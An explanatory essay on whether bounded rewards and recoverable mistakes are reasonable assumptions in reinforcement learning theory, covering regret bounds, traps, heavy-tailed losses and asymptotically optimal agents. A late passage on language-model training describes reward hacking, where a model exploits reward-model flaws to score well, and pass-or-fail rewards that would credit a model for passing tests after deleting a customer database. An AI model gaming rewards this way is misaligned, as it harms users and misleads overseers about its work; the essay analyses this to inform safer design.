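# Bounded rewards and recoverable mistakes: are they reasonable assumptions for high-stakes AI?

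## What does it mean to assume bounded rewards and recoverable mistakes?

Sequential decision theory is the mathematics of making repeated decisions under uncertainty and learning from the results. It covers reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent" or "learner") tries actions and receives a score after each one. Most of the formal guarantees that researchers can give about such programs come from this theory. A typical guarantee is that, given enough steps, the learner will do almost as well on average as if it had known the right behaviour from the start.

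Most of these guarantees require two assumptions. The first is that rewards stay within fixed limits, so no single action can do too much harm. The second is that the learner can make up for any mistake later, so nothing it does permanently shuts it out of good outcomes. People often conflate the two, but the first is about the numbers and the second is about the world, and either can be true while the other is false. Together they are plainly reasonable for a program that picks news headlines, but much less clearly so for one that drives a car or assists in surgery.

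### A robot that chooses routes

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1 point for every time step the trip takes, down to a minimum of 0. The direct route takes 10 time steps but goes through a crowd, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route avoids the crowd but takes 20 time steps.

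The points are the robot's *reward*, and a negative reward is a *loss*. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every situation, such as "take the direct route except on market days".

Suppose first that the crowd is harmless, so the robot returns to the depot in the same condition whichever route it takes. The problem is then a *bandit*, in which each action earns a reward but does not change later situations. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a gambler facing several machines that look identical but pay differently. If the crowd is dangerous, the robot's choice also affects what it can do tomorrow, and the problem becomes a *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which the next state depends on the action and possibly on chance. Here the two states are working and wrecked, and a working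 robot that takes the direct route is wrecked with probability 0.01. A bandit is an MDP with only one state (*Gaussian Processes and Statistical Decision-making in Non-Euclidean Spaces*, 2022).

*Regret* measures how much less total reward the learner collects than the policy it is compared with. For a bandit, Slivkins writes it as

R(T) = μ\*·T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

where T is the number of steps, μ\* is the average reward of the best action and μ(a_t) is the average reward of the action chosen at step t. Count each trip as one step. If the crowd is harmless, the direct route is worth 90 points and the safe route 80, so every trip by the longer road adds 10 to the regret. The robot does not know this at the start and has to try both.

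Regret is *sublinear* when it grows more slowly than T. If it grows like 10√T, for example, total regret is 100 after 100 trips and 1,000 after 10,000 trips, so the average per trip falls from 1 to 0.1 even though the total rises. Good trips later on do not cancel the points lost earlier, because the best policy would have made those good trips too. "Making up for a mistake" in this theory means only spreading the loss over more trips.

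If the crowd is dangerous again, the direct route averages 0.99 × 90, or about 89 points a trip, which still looks better than the safe route's 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route completes an average of 99 deliveries before someone destroys it, for a lifetime total of 8,910 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and keeps earning. The safe route also has the higher expected total for any plan of 23 trips or more. Baumann and colleagues use the example to show that the average over many robots on a single trip is a poor guide to what one robot earns over a long time.

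### Three assumptions

Rewards are *bounded* if they always lie between two fixed finite numbers. The *reward range*, B, is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward. The robot's rewards lie between 0 and 100, so B = 100. Theorists usually rescale rewards to the interval from 0 to 1, which here means dividing by 100. Slivkins lists boundedness among three "essential" assumptions of the basic bandit model and says that the specific interval is for simplicity.

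Bounded rewards guarantee *finite expected loss*, which is a weaker condition. It limits the average loss from any one action over its possible outcomes, but a single loss can still be enormous if such losses are rare enough. Liaw and Plaut (2026) observe in *Learning When Not to Learn* that this condition is enough to justify exploration that ignores risk in a bandit, because a learner can try every action if no trial can add more than a fixed amount to expected regret.

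*Recoverable dynamics* concern states, and no limit on the size of rewards can supply them. Theorists usually secure them in one of two ways.

One way to make mistakes recoverable is to reset the system at the end of each "episode", as when a game starts over or a simulator reloads. A mistake can then harm the robot's prospects only until the episode ends. For the delivery robot, a reset means a new robot at the depot every morning, which somebody has to provide outside a simulator. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes this requirement in its mathematical model. A human can bring the agent back from an irreversible state, but each intervention uses part of a limited budget, and training ends when the budget runs out.

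The other way is to assume a *communicating* MDP, in which some policy leads from any state to any other. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, by Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, defines the *diameter*, D, of an MDP as the longest average time needed to get from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each pair of states. A learner that explores a bad action may land in a poor part of the MDP and need about D steps to get back to a good part, so with rewards between 0 and 1 it loses about D in reward. If a flat battery keeps the delivery robot out of service for what would have been five trips, the robot loses at most 5 × 100 = 500 points. But if the robot can be wrecked, no policy leads back from that state, so D is infinite and a regret bound that contains D as a factor doesn't limit regret.

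The term "ergodic" has more than one definition. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) call an MDP ergodic if a suitable policy leads from any state to any other, and informally describe it as a world where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Baumann and colleagues give the classical definition, which is stricter because it imposes a condition on every fixed policy. Even the weaker condition, known as a communicating MDP, is more than a learner needs. Baumann and colleagues point out that it is enough for the learner to be able to reach, from any state, the states where the best policy operates. A robot, for example, doesn't need to be able to return to its factory packaging.

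A paper can also assume recoverability without mentioning resets or reachability, by choosing a forgiving definition of regret. Auer and colleagues compare the learner's rewards with those the best policy would have earned along its own path. Some other work compares the learner with the best policy only in the states the learner reaches. Under that definition, a wrecked robot has no further regret, because every action open to it earns nothing and so every action counts as optimal. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) rightly classes this definition as a less obvious form of the recoverability assumption.

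### Boundedness and recoverability come apart

Four small cases cover the combinations.

| Case | What the two actions pay | Rewards bounded? | Mistakes recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines | One pays 1 with probability 0.6, the other pays 1 with probability 0.5; otherwise both pay 0 | Yes | Yes |
| A trap | One pays 1 and changes nothing; the other pays 0 and leads to a state that pays 0 for ever | Yes | No |
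| Gaussian rewards | Both pay a normally distributed amount with standard deviation 1; the means are 1 and 0.5 | No | Yes |
| Losses with no floor | One pays 1; the other loses 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on | No | No |

In the slot machine example, each pull of the worse machine yields 0.1 less reward on average than a pull of the better one. A hundred such pulls reduce the expected total reward by 10, which is 0.001 per pull when spread over 10,000 pulls.

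In the trap case, a learner that takes one wrong action at the first step loses 1,000 units of reward if the run was planned for 1,000 steps, and a million if it was planned for a million. Its average regret is 1 per step however long the run, even though every reward is between 0 and 1. Tighter limits would not help, because if rewards ran from 0 to 0.01, the learner would still lose everything there was to gain. The delivery robot's rewards are also bounded, but the crowd can still put it permanently out of service.

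The lack of a lower limit on rewards is not, by itself, a problem. Gaussian rewards violate the boundedness assumption, since a normal distribution gives some probability to a loss of any size, but very large losses are rare. The worse action gives a reward below −5 about once in 50 million tries, and its average reward is 0.5 lower than the better action's. According to *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019), the analysis for rewards between 0 and 1 carries over directly to Gaussian rewards if the means lie in a known interval, with a change to one inequality in the proof. The same is true of "subgaussian" rewards, whose extreme values are at least as rare.

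It becomes a problem when the average loss is infinite. In the last row, each possible loss multiplied by its probability is 1 (2 × 1/2, 4 × 1/4, 8 × 1/8), and the list never ends, so the expected loss is infinite. A single try is therefore enough to make expected regret infinite, and good behaviour afterwards can't reduce it. Liaw and Plaut prove a similar result for learners that explore without caution.

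A mistake can be recoverable even when losses are unbounded, as long as the expected loss is finite. Suppose we change the probabilities of losing 2, 4, 8 and so on to 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on. There is still no limit on the loss, and the distribution is still *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are common enough to dominate averages (its variance is infinite). But the expected loss is now 3. Since the good action gives a reward of 1, the mistake lowers the expected reward by 4, a finite amount, so it is recoverable again.

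Resets do not solve the infinite-mean case. A new robot every morning would rescue the learner in the trap, but here a loss already suffered stays in the total. The damage is still less final than a trap, because any loss that occurs is finite and a long enough run can make up for it. With 1,000 steps planned and at most 1 point to gain at each, a loss of 1,024 or more is beyond repair, and each try has a 1 in 512 chance of causing one. With a million steps planned, a loss must reach 1,048,576 to be beyond repair, and the chance per try is about 1 in 524,000. Liaw and Plaut concede the equivalent point about their own model, where errors are irreparable only relative to a fixed horizon T. They suggest inescapable trap states as a way to model errors that remain irreparable however long the horizon.

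### Catastrophes, and the charge against learning theory

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses *catastrophe* to mean any kind of irreparable harm, whatever its scale. Its examples include attacks on critical infrastructure, serious medical errors and the crash of a single robotic vehicle. A harm is irreparable if nothing done later can compensate for it. By this definition, the destruction of one delivery robot is a catastrophe, but a blizzard that costs the delivery company a week's income is not if the company can earn the money back in spring.

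Their formal model also combines bounded payoffs with irreparable harm. Each payoff lies between 0 and 1 and represents the chance of getting through that step without catastrophe. The agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is its chance of getting through the whole run. If every payoff is 0.99, the product over 100 steps is about 0.37. A single payoff of 0 makes the product 0, and no later payoff can raise it.

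Sublinear regret is the wrong target for such an agent. Suppose that for a fleet of robots, regret is the number of wrecks, and it grows like the square root of the number of trips. After a million trips there are 1,000 wrecks, but the algorithm still meets its guarantee because the average has dropped to one per thousand trips. Plaut, Zhu and Russell instead ask for *subconstant* regret, which means that total regret, not just the average, must go to zero as the planned number of steps T grows. They measure regret against a *mentor*, a supervisor the agent can ask what to do in its current situation.

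They argue that nearly all of learning theory assumes, openly or tacitly, that catastrophes cannot happen. Liaw and Plaut make the same claim about sequential decision-making in particular. Both papers discuss exceptions, including models with explicit safety constraints and earlier work on learners that ask for help. The claim seems a fair description of mainstream theory, and it is not new. Moldovan and Abbeel complained in 2012 that almost every exploration technique presumed ergodicity, and that authors presented this as a harmless technicality although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. Their example was a robot helicopter, which cannot recover on its own after a crash.

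The assumption that mistakes are recoverable is easy to miss because a model can correctly describe what happens to the learner and leave out what happens to everyone else. Medical trials were the original application of bandits, and Slivkins uses them as a standard example. A patient arrives, the doctor picks a treatment, its effectiveness is a number between 0 and 1, and the next patient arrives. A death can enter this model as a 0. The learner recovers completely, because the next patient is a fresh draw from the same population, but the formula for regret does not account for the death being permanent for the patient.

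Every model idealises, so a false assumption is a problem only if dropping it changes the conclusions. Dropping bounded rewards sometimes changes almost nothing, as in the Gaussian case, where the guarantee still holds once one inequality is replaced with another. The recoverability assumption can matter much more. *Online Resource Allocation with an Endogenous Markov State* (2026) studies how to allocate a resource over time when each decision also changes the state of the system. Its method keeps regret to the order of √T when the best solution is unique and a reachability condition holds, roughly that under optimal play every relevant state leads to every other. The paper shows that without this condition, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in every instance of the problem, because the learner may be unable to reach the states it needs to visit.

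## Why do learning algorithms assume bounded rewards?

Theorists assume bounded rewards mainly because it helps them prove results. Textbooks often introduce the assumption for planning, where it matters less than it seems to. It matters more when a learner has to judge how far a sample average can be from the true mean, and when it loses reward by trying something new.

### Planning with discounted rewards

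Start with a learner that already knows the MDP and only has to compute the best policy. Over an endless run, total reward is usually infinite, so theorists multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by g^t, where the *discount factor* g is at least 0 and less than 1. The *value* of a policy is its expected discounted total. If every reward lies between 0 and B, every value lies between 0 and

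B + gB + g²B + … = B/(1 − g)

With B = 100 and g = 0.99, no policy for the delivery robot is worth more than 10,000 points. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding limit for B = 1.

A standard way to find the best policy is value iteration. It keeps a table Q with one estimate for each state s and action a, and repeatedly applies the *Bellman update*, written U here:

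(UQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + g · E[max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and E is the expected value. The update is a *contraction*, meaning that it brings any two tables closer together by at least the factor g. Write ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖ for the largest difference between matching entries. The proof takes two lines:

|(UQ₁)(s,a) − (UQ₂)(s,a)| = g · |E[max Q₁(s′,a′) − max Q₂(s′,a′)]|

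≤ g · ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

The rewards cancel in the first line. The second line holds because the maxima of two lists can't differ by more than the largest difference between their corresponding entries. The update leaves the correct table unchanged, so k rounds reduce the error to at most g^k times its starting size. Suppose the robot only ever takes the safe route and earns 80 points a trip. The true value of doing so is 80/(1 − 0.99) = 8,000. An estimate that starts at 0 rises to 80 and then to 159.2, and the error falls by 1% a round.

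B does not appear in the proof, because discounting alone shrinks the error. Bounded rewards only ensure that the starting error is finite. If rewards had no limit, the starting error could be infinite, and 99% of an infinite error is still infinite. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2026) proves in separate lemmas that bounded rewards keep the updated values bounded and that discounting makes the update contract. In a finite table, rewards are automatically bounded if each expected reward is finite, since a finite list of numbers has a largest entry. The assumption therefore restricts planning only when there are infinitely many states or actions.

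The size of B also matters little here, because the number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of the starting error. At g = 0.99, about 920 rounds reduce an error of 10,000 points to below 1 point, and a reward range 10,000 times larger would only double the number of rounds.

### From a range to a confidence interval

A learner that doesn't know the rewards has to estimate them from averages, which is much harder without a bound. For example, fifty uneventful trips are compatible with almost any average reward if a one-in-a-million loss can be large enough to outweigh all the other rewards.

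Hoeffding's inequality uses B to rule this out. Take n independent rewards from the same action, all within a range of B. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean is above the observed average by no more than

B · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

The same limit holds in the other direction, so after 50 trips with B = 100, the robot can be 95% confident that a route's true mean is at most 17.3 points above its average so far. Halving that margin takes four times as many trips.

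*UCB1*, a standard bandit algorithm whose name stands for "upper confidence bound", is built on this inequality. At step t it gives each action a score,

average reward so far + B · √( 2 ln t / n )

where n is the number of times it has tried that action, and then takes the action with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It is Hoeffding's margin with δ = 1/t⁴, so the intervals become more reliable as the run goes on.

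The regret bound follows in a few steps. Let the *gap* be the difference between the best action's mean reward and a worse action's mean reward, and suppose that all the confidence intervals hold. The best action's score is then at least its true mean. The worse action's score is at most its own true mean plus twice its bonus. UCB1 can therefore choose the worse action only while twice the bonus is at least as large as the gap, which means

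n ≤ 8 · B² · ln T / gap²

Each of these choices reduces expected reward by one gap, so the total reduction from the action is about 8 · B² · ln T / gap. The rare cases in which an interval fails add only a constant. Chen and colleagues use the same argument for a nearly identical algorithm with Gaussian rewards. A more general result in *Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) also gives a reduction of order (B²/gap) · log T for rewards within a range of B.

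For the robot with a harmless crowd, B is 100 and the gap between the routes is 10, so the bound is 8,000 · ln T. After a million trips that is about 110,000 points, or 1% of what the robot would lose by always taking the longer road. After a thousand trips the bound is about 55,000 points, which is correct but not useful, because even the worst possible behaviour loses only 10,000.

Part of the looseness comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores how much the rewards vary within their range. Bernstein's inequality uses both the range and the variance. Suppose a route's rewards have a standard deviation of 5 points within the range of 100. After 1,000 trips, Hoeffding's inequality places the true mean within 4.3 points of the average with 95% confidence, while the version of Bernstein's inequality in Chen and colleagues places it within 0.8. The range has less effect in Bernstein's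 inequality because its term shrinks like 1/n, instead of 1/√n as in Hoeffding's.

### What "without loss of generality" hides

Chen and colleagues follow common practice in scaling rewards to lie between 0 and 1 "without loss of generality". This is algebraically correct. Dividing the robot's rewards by 100 reduces the gap from 10 to 0.1, and the bound becomes 8 · ln T / 0.1 = 80 · ln T. Multiplying by 100 to return to points gives 8,000 · ln T again. Rescaling had moved one factor of B into the gap and the other into the unit of regret. Auer and colleagues state that for rewards between r_min and r_max, their bounds need an extra factor of r_max − r_min.

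The scaling hides how much the stakes differ between problems. One unit of regret becomes the difference between the best and the worst outcome possible in a single step, so a regret of 100 units can be as bad as 100 late parcels in one problem and 100 deaths in another.

The designer also has to know B before dividing by it. If B is set to 100 when a loss of 10,000 is possible, the confidence intervals are about a hundred times too narrow and the guarantee no longer applies. Setting B high to allow for disasters has the perverse effect of making the algorithm explore more, because the bonus for uncertainty grows with B and the number of times UCB1 may try a bad action grows with B².

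### Optimism and the price of a trial

UCB1 follows a principle called *optimism in the face of uncertainty*, which Chen and colleagues trace to Lai and Robbins (1985). The learner assumes each action is as good as the evidence allows. It collects the reward if this assumption is right, and otherwise lowers the action's score and moves on. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Azar and colleagues, reports that almost all reinforcement learning algorithms with polynomial bounds on the data they need explore this way.

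For an action the learner has never tried, n is 0 and the bonus is infinite, so UCB1 starts by trying every action once. If one of the robot's roads leads over a collapsed bridge, the robot will take that road during its first few trips because it has no data on it.

Chen and colleagues write regret in a way that shows when this is affordable:

regret = sum over actions of (gap × number of tries)

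A good algorithm tries each inferior action only about log T times in T steps, but it must try an action at least once to learn about it from experience. It can't control the gap between that action's expected reward and the best action's. If rewards are bounded, no gap exceeds B, so trying each of A actions once loses at most A · B in total, which becomes negligible per step over a long enough run. Liaw and Plaut object that optimism effectively assumes later gains can offset early mistakes. They recommend pessimism for high-stakes settings, which means preferring inaction when there is little evidence.

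### Learning when actions change the state

In an MDP, a limit on each reward isn't enough, because one bad action can lead to many bad rewards. The two best-known regret guarantees deal with this differently.

Auer and colleagues designed an algorithm called UCRL2 for communicating MDPs. UCRL2 uses confidence intervals to form the set of all MDPs that fit the data so far. It then picks the MDP in that set with the highest achievable average reward and follows the best policy for it. It recalculates when the number of times it has taken some action in some state has doubled. With S states, A actions and diameter D, its regret after T steps is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

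34 · B · D · S · √( A · T · ln(T/δ) )

Auer and colleagues state this with B = 1. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below 0.015 · √(DSAT) on every such MDP once T is large enough. D expresses the recoverability assumption, because it limits how long the learner needs to get back from a bad part of the MDP.

The guarantee describes how fast regret grows, and the number of steps it requires is discouraging. For a small problem with 20 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 10, UCRL2's theorem guarantees an average regret below 0.1 per step, with 95% confidence, only after about a trillion steps. Later work tightened the bound. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) replaced Hoeffding's inequality with a Bernstein inequality and reduced the factor D to √D. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical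 Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) reached √(DSAT) up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound. Both papers still assume a finite diameter. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) does too, and it also assumes that every reward is 0 or 1 when it bounds the best achievable regret.

Azar and colleagues instead assume that the environment resets after every episode of H steps. Their algorithm, UCBVI, adds optimism directly to the estimated values. According to Chen and colleagues, every estimate starts at H, the highest possible total reward in an episode when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Without a bound on rewards, there would be no such starting value. For long runs, UCBVI's regret is of order √(HSAT), again with a factor of B for other reward ranges. The diameter no longer appears in the formula because a mistake on the first step of an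 episode can reduce the total reward by at most B · H before the reset.

Discounted problems often have neither resets nor a finite diameter. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (2020) notes that a learner may enter bad states in its first few steps and have no restart, and calls this a fundamental limitation. The paper gets its regret bound by using the forgiving definition, which measures regret only at the states the learner reaches.

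Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, argues that regret suits settings where occasional mistakes are tolerable, and that a clinical trial cannot give patients a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while an algorithm converges. He prefers "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantees, under which the learned policy will, with high probability, be close to the best one after a stated number of episodes. Such a guarantee is more useful to whoever uses the finished policy, but it does little for the patients in the trial, because in its basic form it doesn't limit harm during learning. According to Steier, the number of episodes needed is of order SAH³/ε², where ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy. With S = 20 states, A = 4 actions, H = 10 steps per episode and ε = 0.1, that is 8 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

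### Is the assumption universal?

Several branches of the theory don't assume bounded rewards. The oldest is *linear-quadratic control*, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control signal, plus random noise, and the cost is quadratic. Suppose the delivery robot is x centimetres from the centre of its lane and the cost at each step is x². Without a control signal, the robot drifts to 1.2x on average at the next step. Since x can be arbitrarily large, the cost has no upper limit.

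The cost grows in a known way and steering can undo the damage, so learning is still possible, and some algorithms for linear-quadratic control achieve regret of order √T. If the robot steers back by 0.7x at each step, it ends up at 0.5x on average. A mistake that leaves it 100 centimetres off centre then adds 10,000 + 2,500 + 625 + …, or about 13,300, to its expected total cost. If it never steers, the same mistake puts it more than 9 kilometres off course after 50 steps. Analyses of learning in this setting therefore assume that some controller can stabilise the system, which is a form of recoverability, even though they don't assume bounded costs. Many also give the learner such a controller at the start.

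*Adaptive Partitioning and Learning for Stochastic Control of Diffusion Processes* (Jin, Xu and Yang, 2025) goes beyond the linear case to study systems with random drift, such as asset prices, where the state is unbounded and the reward can grow like any fixed power of the state. Its algorithm learns only inside a ball around the origin, with a radius chosen to control regret, and the proof needs more sophisticated tools than the usual Hoeffding-type inequalities. Regret is sublinear if extreme starting states are rare enough. But the system restarts after each episode, so this paper also assumes that mistakes are recoverable.

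In bandits, Bubeck and colleagues' work on heavy-tailed rewards departs most clearly from the assumption of bounded rewards. They assume only that the average of |reward|^(1+ε) is below a known number u, for some ε between 0 and 1. With ε = 1, this amounts to a limit on the variance, and smaller values of ε allow heavier tails.

An ordinary average is unreliable under these conditions because a single extreme value can dominate it. Suppose nine trips pay 80, 82, 78, 81, −5,000, 79, 80, 83 and 77. Their average is −484. One remedy is the *median of means*: split the data into blocks, average each block, and take the median of those averages. With three blocks of three trips, the block averages are 80, −1,613 and 80, so the median is 80. Another remedy is to count any reward beyond a cutoff as 0, with a cutoff that rises as data accumulate. Bubeck and colleagues put such estimates into a UCB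 rule in place of the ordinary average. For the version with a cutoff, each worse action adds regret of at most

8 · (4u/gap)^(1/ε) · log T + 5 · gap

They also prove that this dependence on the gap is unavoidable. A second bound does not depend on the gap and grows like T^(1/(1+ε)), up to logarithmic factors. The last column of the table gives this growth for a million steps, without constants or logarithms.

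| ε | Dependence on the gap | Growth with T | At T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (finite variance) | 1/gap | T^0.5 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1/gap² | T^0.67 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1/gap¹⁰ | T^0.91 | 285,000 |

With finite variance, the rates are of the same order as for bounded rewards. As ε approaches 0, the growth rate approaches T and the guarantee becomes empty. The earlier example of doubling losses with an average of 3 satisfies the condition for every ε below 1, while the version with an infinite average satisfies it for none. This is as expected, because regret is the gap times the number of tries, so a few tries add only finite regret if the gap is finite, but even one adds infinite regret if the gap is infinite. Trial and error in a bandit therefore needs the expected loss to be finite, while a limit on each individual loss is convenient but not necessary.

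The robust estimate in the example was 80 because it ignored the one trip that lost 5,000 points, which is the trip a safety engineer would ask about. Ignoring that trip is justified only if u is right, because u limits how much rare extremes can contribute to the true mean. *Bandit algorithms* (2020) points out that the algorithm must be given this limit in advance, but u is a guess for a system whose worst failures nobody has observed yet. The paper also proves that no algorithm with logarithmic regret can be statistically robust, meaning that its guarantee would still hold if its assumptions about the tails were wrong. Robustness is possible if regret is allowed to grow slightly faster.

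Not all learning algorithms assume bounded rewards. Theorists have replaced the assumption with weaker conditions where they needed to, but these still require some advance knowledge about extreme rewards. None of the examples above allows a mistake that permanently rules out good outcomes.

### Clipped rewards and pass-or-fail rewards

Engineers also bound rewards, usually to make training stable. DeepMind's early Atari agents, from 2013 and 2015, learned many video games with the same settings. Because scores differ greatly between games, the designers clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a captured ghost at least 200, but both counted as 1 after clipping. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2026) lists how rewards are clipped among the small decisions that the outcome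 of training depends on.

Clipping can change which policy is best, unlike the rescaling that theorists have in mind, which divides all rewards by the same positive number. Suppose the delivery robot earns 90 points for a delivery and loses a million for injuring a pedestrian. After clipping, these become 1 and −1, so two deliveries outweigh an injury.

Recent training of language models often uses an even coarser scale. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program checks the model's answer and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Suppose a model has to repair some software. If the tests fail, it scores 0 whether it changed nothing or deleted the customer database. If the tests pass, it scores 1 even if it deleted the database. A method that deletes data and passes 81% of the time therefore scores higher than a careful method that passes 80% of the time. Developers can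 add other training signals to correct this, but the pass-or-fail reward does not register the deletion. The problem comes from using two values for three outcomes rather than from the bound, since a scale with 1 for a pass, 0 for a harmless failure and −10 for destruction is also bounded.

There is also a safety argument for bounding training rewards. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. The language model is then trained to get high scores from the reward model. Because the reward model is imperfect, it gives some bad answers very high scores. A language model that finds these answers is *reward hacking*, which means it scores well without doing what people wanted. Bounding the reward limits how much it can gain from these mistaken scores.

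Suppose a mediocre answer scores 0, a good answer scores 3, and a nonsense answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model scores 40. Moving from the good answer to the nonsense gains 37 points, about twelve times as much as moving from the mediocre answer to the good one. The S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes all scores into the range from 0 to 1, so these three become 0.50, 0.95 and almost exactly 1. Moving from the good answer to the nonsense now gains only about a tenth as much as moving from the mediocre answer to the good one, so the incentive to hack is much weaker, though it remains.

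The same function does harm at the low end of the scale. It turns a score of −3 for an unhelpful answer into 0.05 and a score of −40 for a dangerous answer into almost exactly 0, so the difference between them nearly disappears from training. The argument from reward hacking supports only an upper limit, which is the only limit in Liaw and Plaut's model. The reward for acting can't exceed 1, but it can be arbitrarily negative. They chose this because a single action can be catastrophic but rarely brings an arbitrarily large benefit.

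## What happens when a mistake cannot be undone?

Even if every reward lies between 0 and 1, one wrong action can put a learner in a trap it cannot escape, where it loses nearly all the reward it could have earned. Without further assumptions, no learner can be sure of avoiding such traps.

### Heaven or Hell

Plaut and colleagues show this with a small MDP they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The learner starts in a state with two untried actions. One leads to Heaven, where every step gives a reward of 1, and the other leads to Hell, where every step gives a reward of 0. Neither place has an exit. The learner may know all of this except which action leads to Heaven.

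Suppose the first step gives no reward, so going to Heaven yields T − 1 points over a run of T steps. Let p be the probability that the learner picks the left-hand action.

- If the left-hand action leads to Heaven, expected regret is (1 − p)(T − 1).
- If the left-hand action leads to Hell, expected regret is p(T − 1).

The two expected regrets add up to T − 1, so at least one of them is (T − 1)/2 or more, whatever p is. No learner can guarantee expected regret below about T/2, which is 500,000 points over a million steps, because the first evidence about either action arrives too late for the learner to use it.

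If the actions gave the same rewards but left the learner where it was, it could try one action, see whether the reward was 1 or 0, and know what to do from then on. If it chose that first action by coin toss, its expected regret would be half a point. Rewards have the same range in both versions, so the difference between half a point and half a million arises entirely because the learner can't undo its first action in the original version.

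A third action could give a reward of 0.9 and leave the learner at the start. A learner that always takes this action falls behind the best policy by about 0.1 per step, or 100,000 points over a million steps. A learner that chooses between the other two by coin toss falls behind by 500,000 on average, so always taking the third action is clearly better. But the regret of both strategies grows in proportion to T, so both fail the standard test of sublinear regret.

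Real choices usually come with some hint about which action is dangerous. Plaut and colleagues use the problem to argue that a learner needs something extra, and they sort earlier work by what it supplies. Most of it assumes errors are recoverable. A smaller part gives the learner enough knowledge in advance to avoid disaster, and a few papers let the learner ask for help.

### Agents that have to try everything

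Another response is to set the learner a weaker goal than sublinear regret, which requires it to do about as well as it could have done from the beginning. *Asymptotic optimality* only requires the learner to end up doing as well as possible from the situation it has reached by then. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this weaker goal leads to ruin in a dangerous environment.

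The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 and is never reset. At each step, its shortfall is the difference between the most that any policy could expect to earn from then on and what its own policy can expect to earn, with both amounts discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if this shortfall shrinks to zero, with probability 1, in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a program could calculate. For *weak* asymptotic optimality, only the running average of the shortfall has to go to zero.

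An agent can meet the strong version. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) constructs one called Inq, which is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. The difficulty is that such an agent has to explore less and less often but never stop. For example, if an agent explores with probability 1/t at step t, it explores about 14 times on average in the first million steps and 21 times in the first billion, and the total has no upper limit.

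The theorem about ruin needs one assumption, called *No Heaven*, which is that in the real environment the agent's prospects never approach the maximum of 1 and stay close to it. If they did, the agent could stop exploring with little to lose. The Heaven in the earlier problem breaks this assumption, but a Heaven with a reward of 0.9 per step would not.

The main step in the proof is a "Try Everything" lemma, which implies that an asymptotically optimal delivery robot must keep crossing a frozen canal for as long as it has the chance. Suppose instead that the robot has crossed five times, with poor results, and never crosses again, although it keeps arriving at the bank. Now imagine a second world that is identical except that a sixth crossing brings the maximum reward for ever. This world is absurd but computable, so the robot has to do well there too. Since the robot never makes the sixth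 crossing, its experience and behaviour are the same in both worlds. In the second world, it therefore passes up a value of 1 every time it reaches the bank, and the gap never closes, which contradicts asymptotic optimality. The same argument works for any number of crossings.

If each crossing has a 1% chance of breaking the ice, the robot has a 37% chance of surviving 100 crossings and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. Its chance of surviving infinitely many crossings is zero. Cohen, Catt and Hutter conclude more generally that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible when the agent no longer keeps meeting a recognisable situation in which some course of action would cause the event with at least a fixed probability.

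If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable even to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call being "incapacitated". They concede that this is no handicap for a chess program. But for a robot in a city, it would mean losing most of its abilities. The theorem also covers events that harm someone else, such as the robot injuring a pedestrian.

Cohen and colleagues also ran a small experiment on a 10 × 10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every later step, which is still bounded. Inq and two weakly asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps, while an agent that left exploration to a mentor avoided them.

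### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem has no time scale, so an agent could be certain to destroy itself eventually and still outlast everyone with an interest in it. With the 1/t schedule, for example, the expected number of explorations reaches 100 only after about 10^43 steps.

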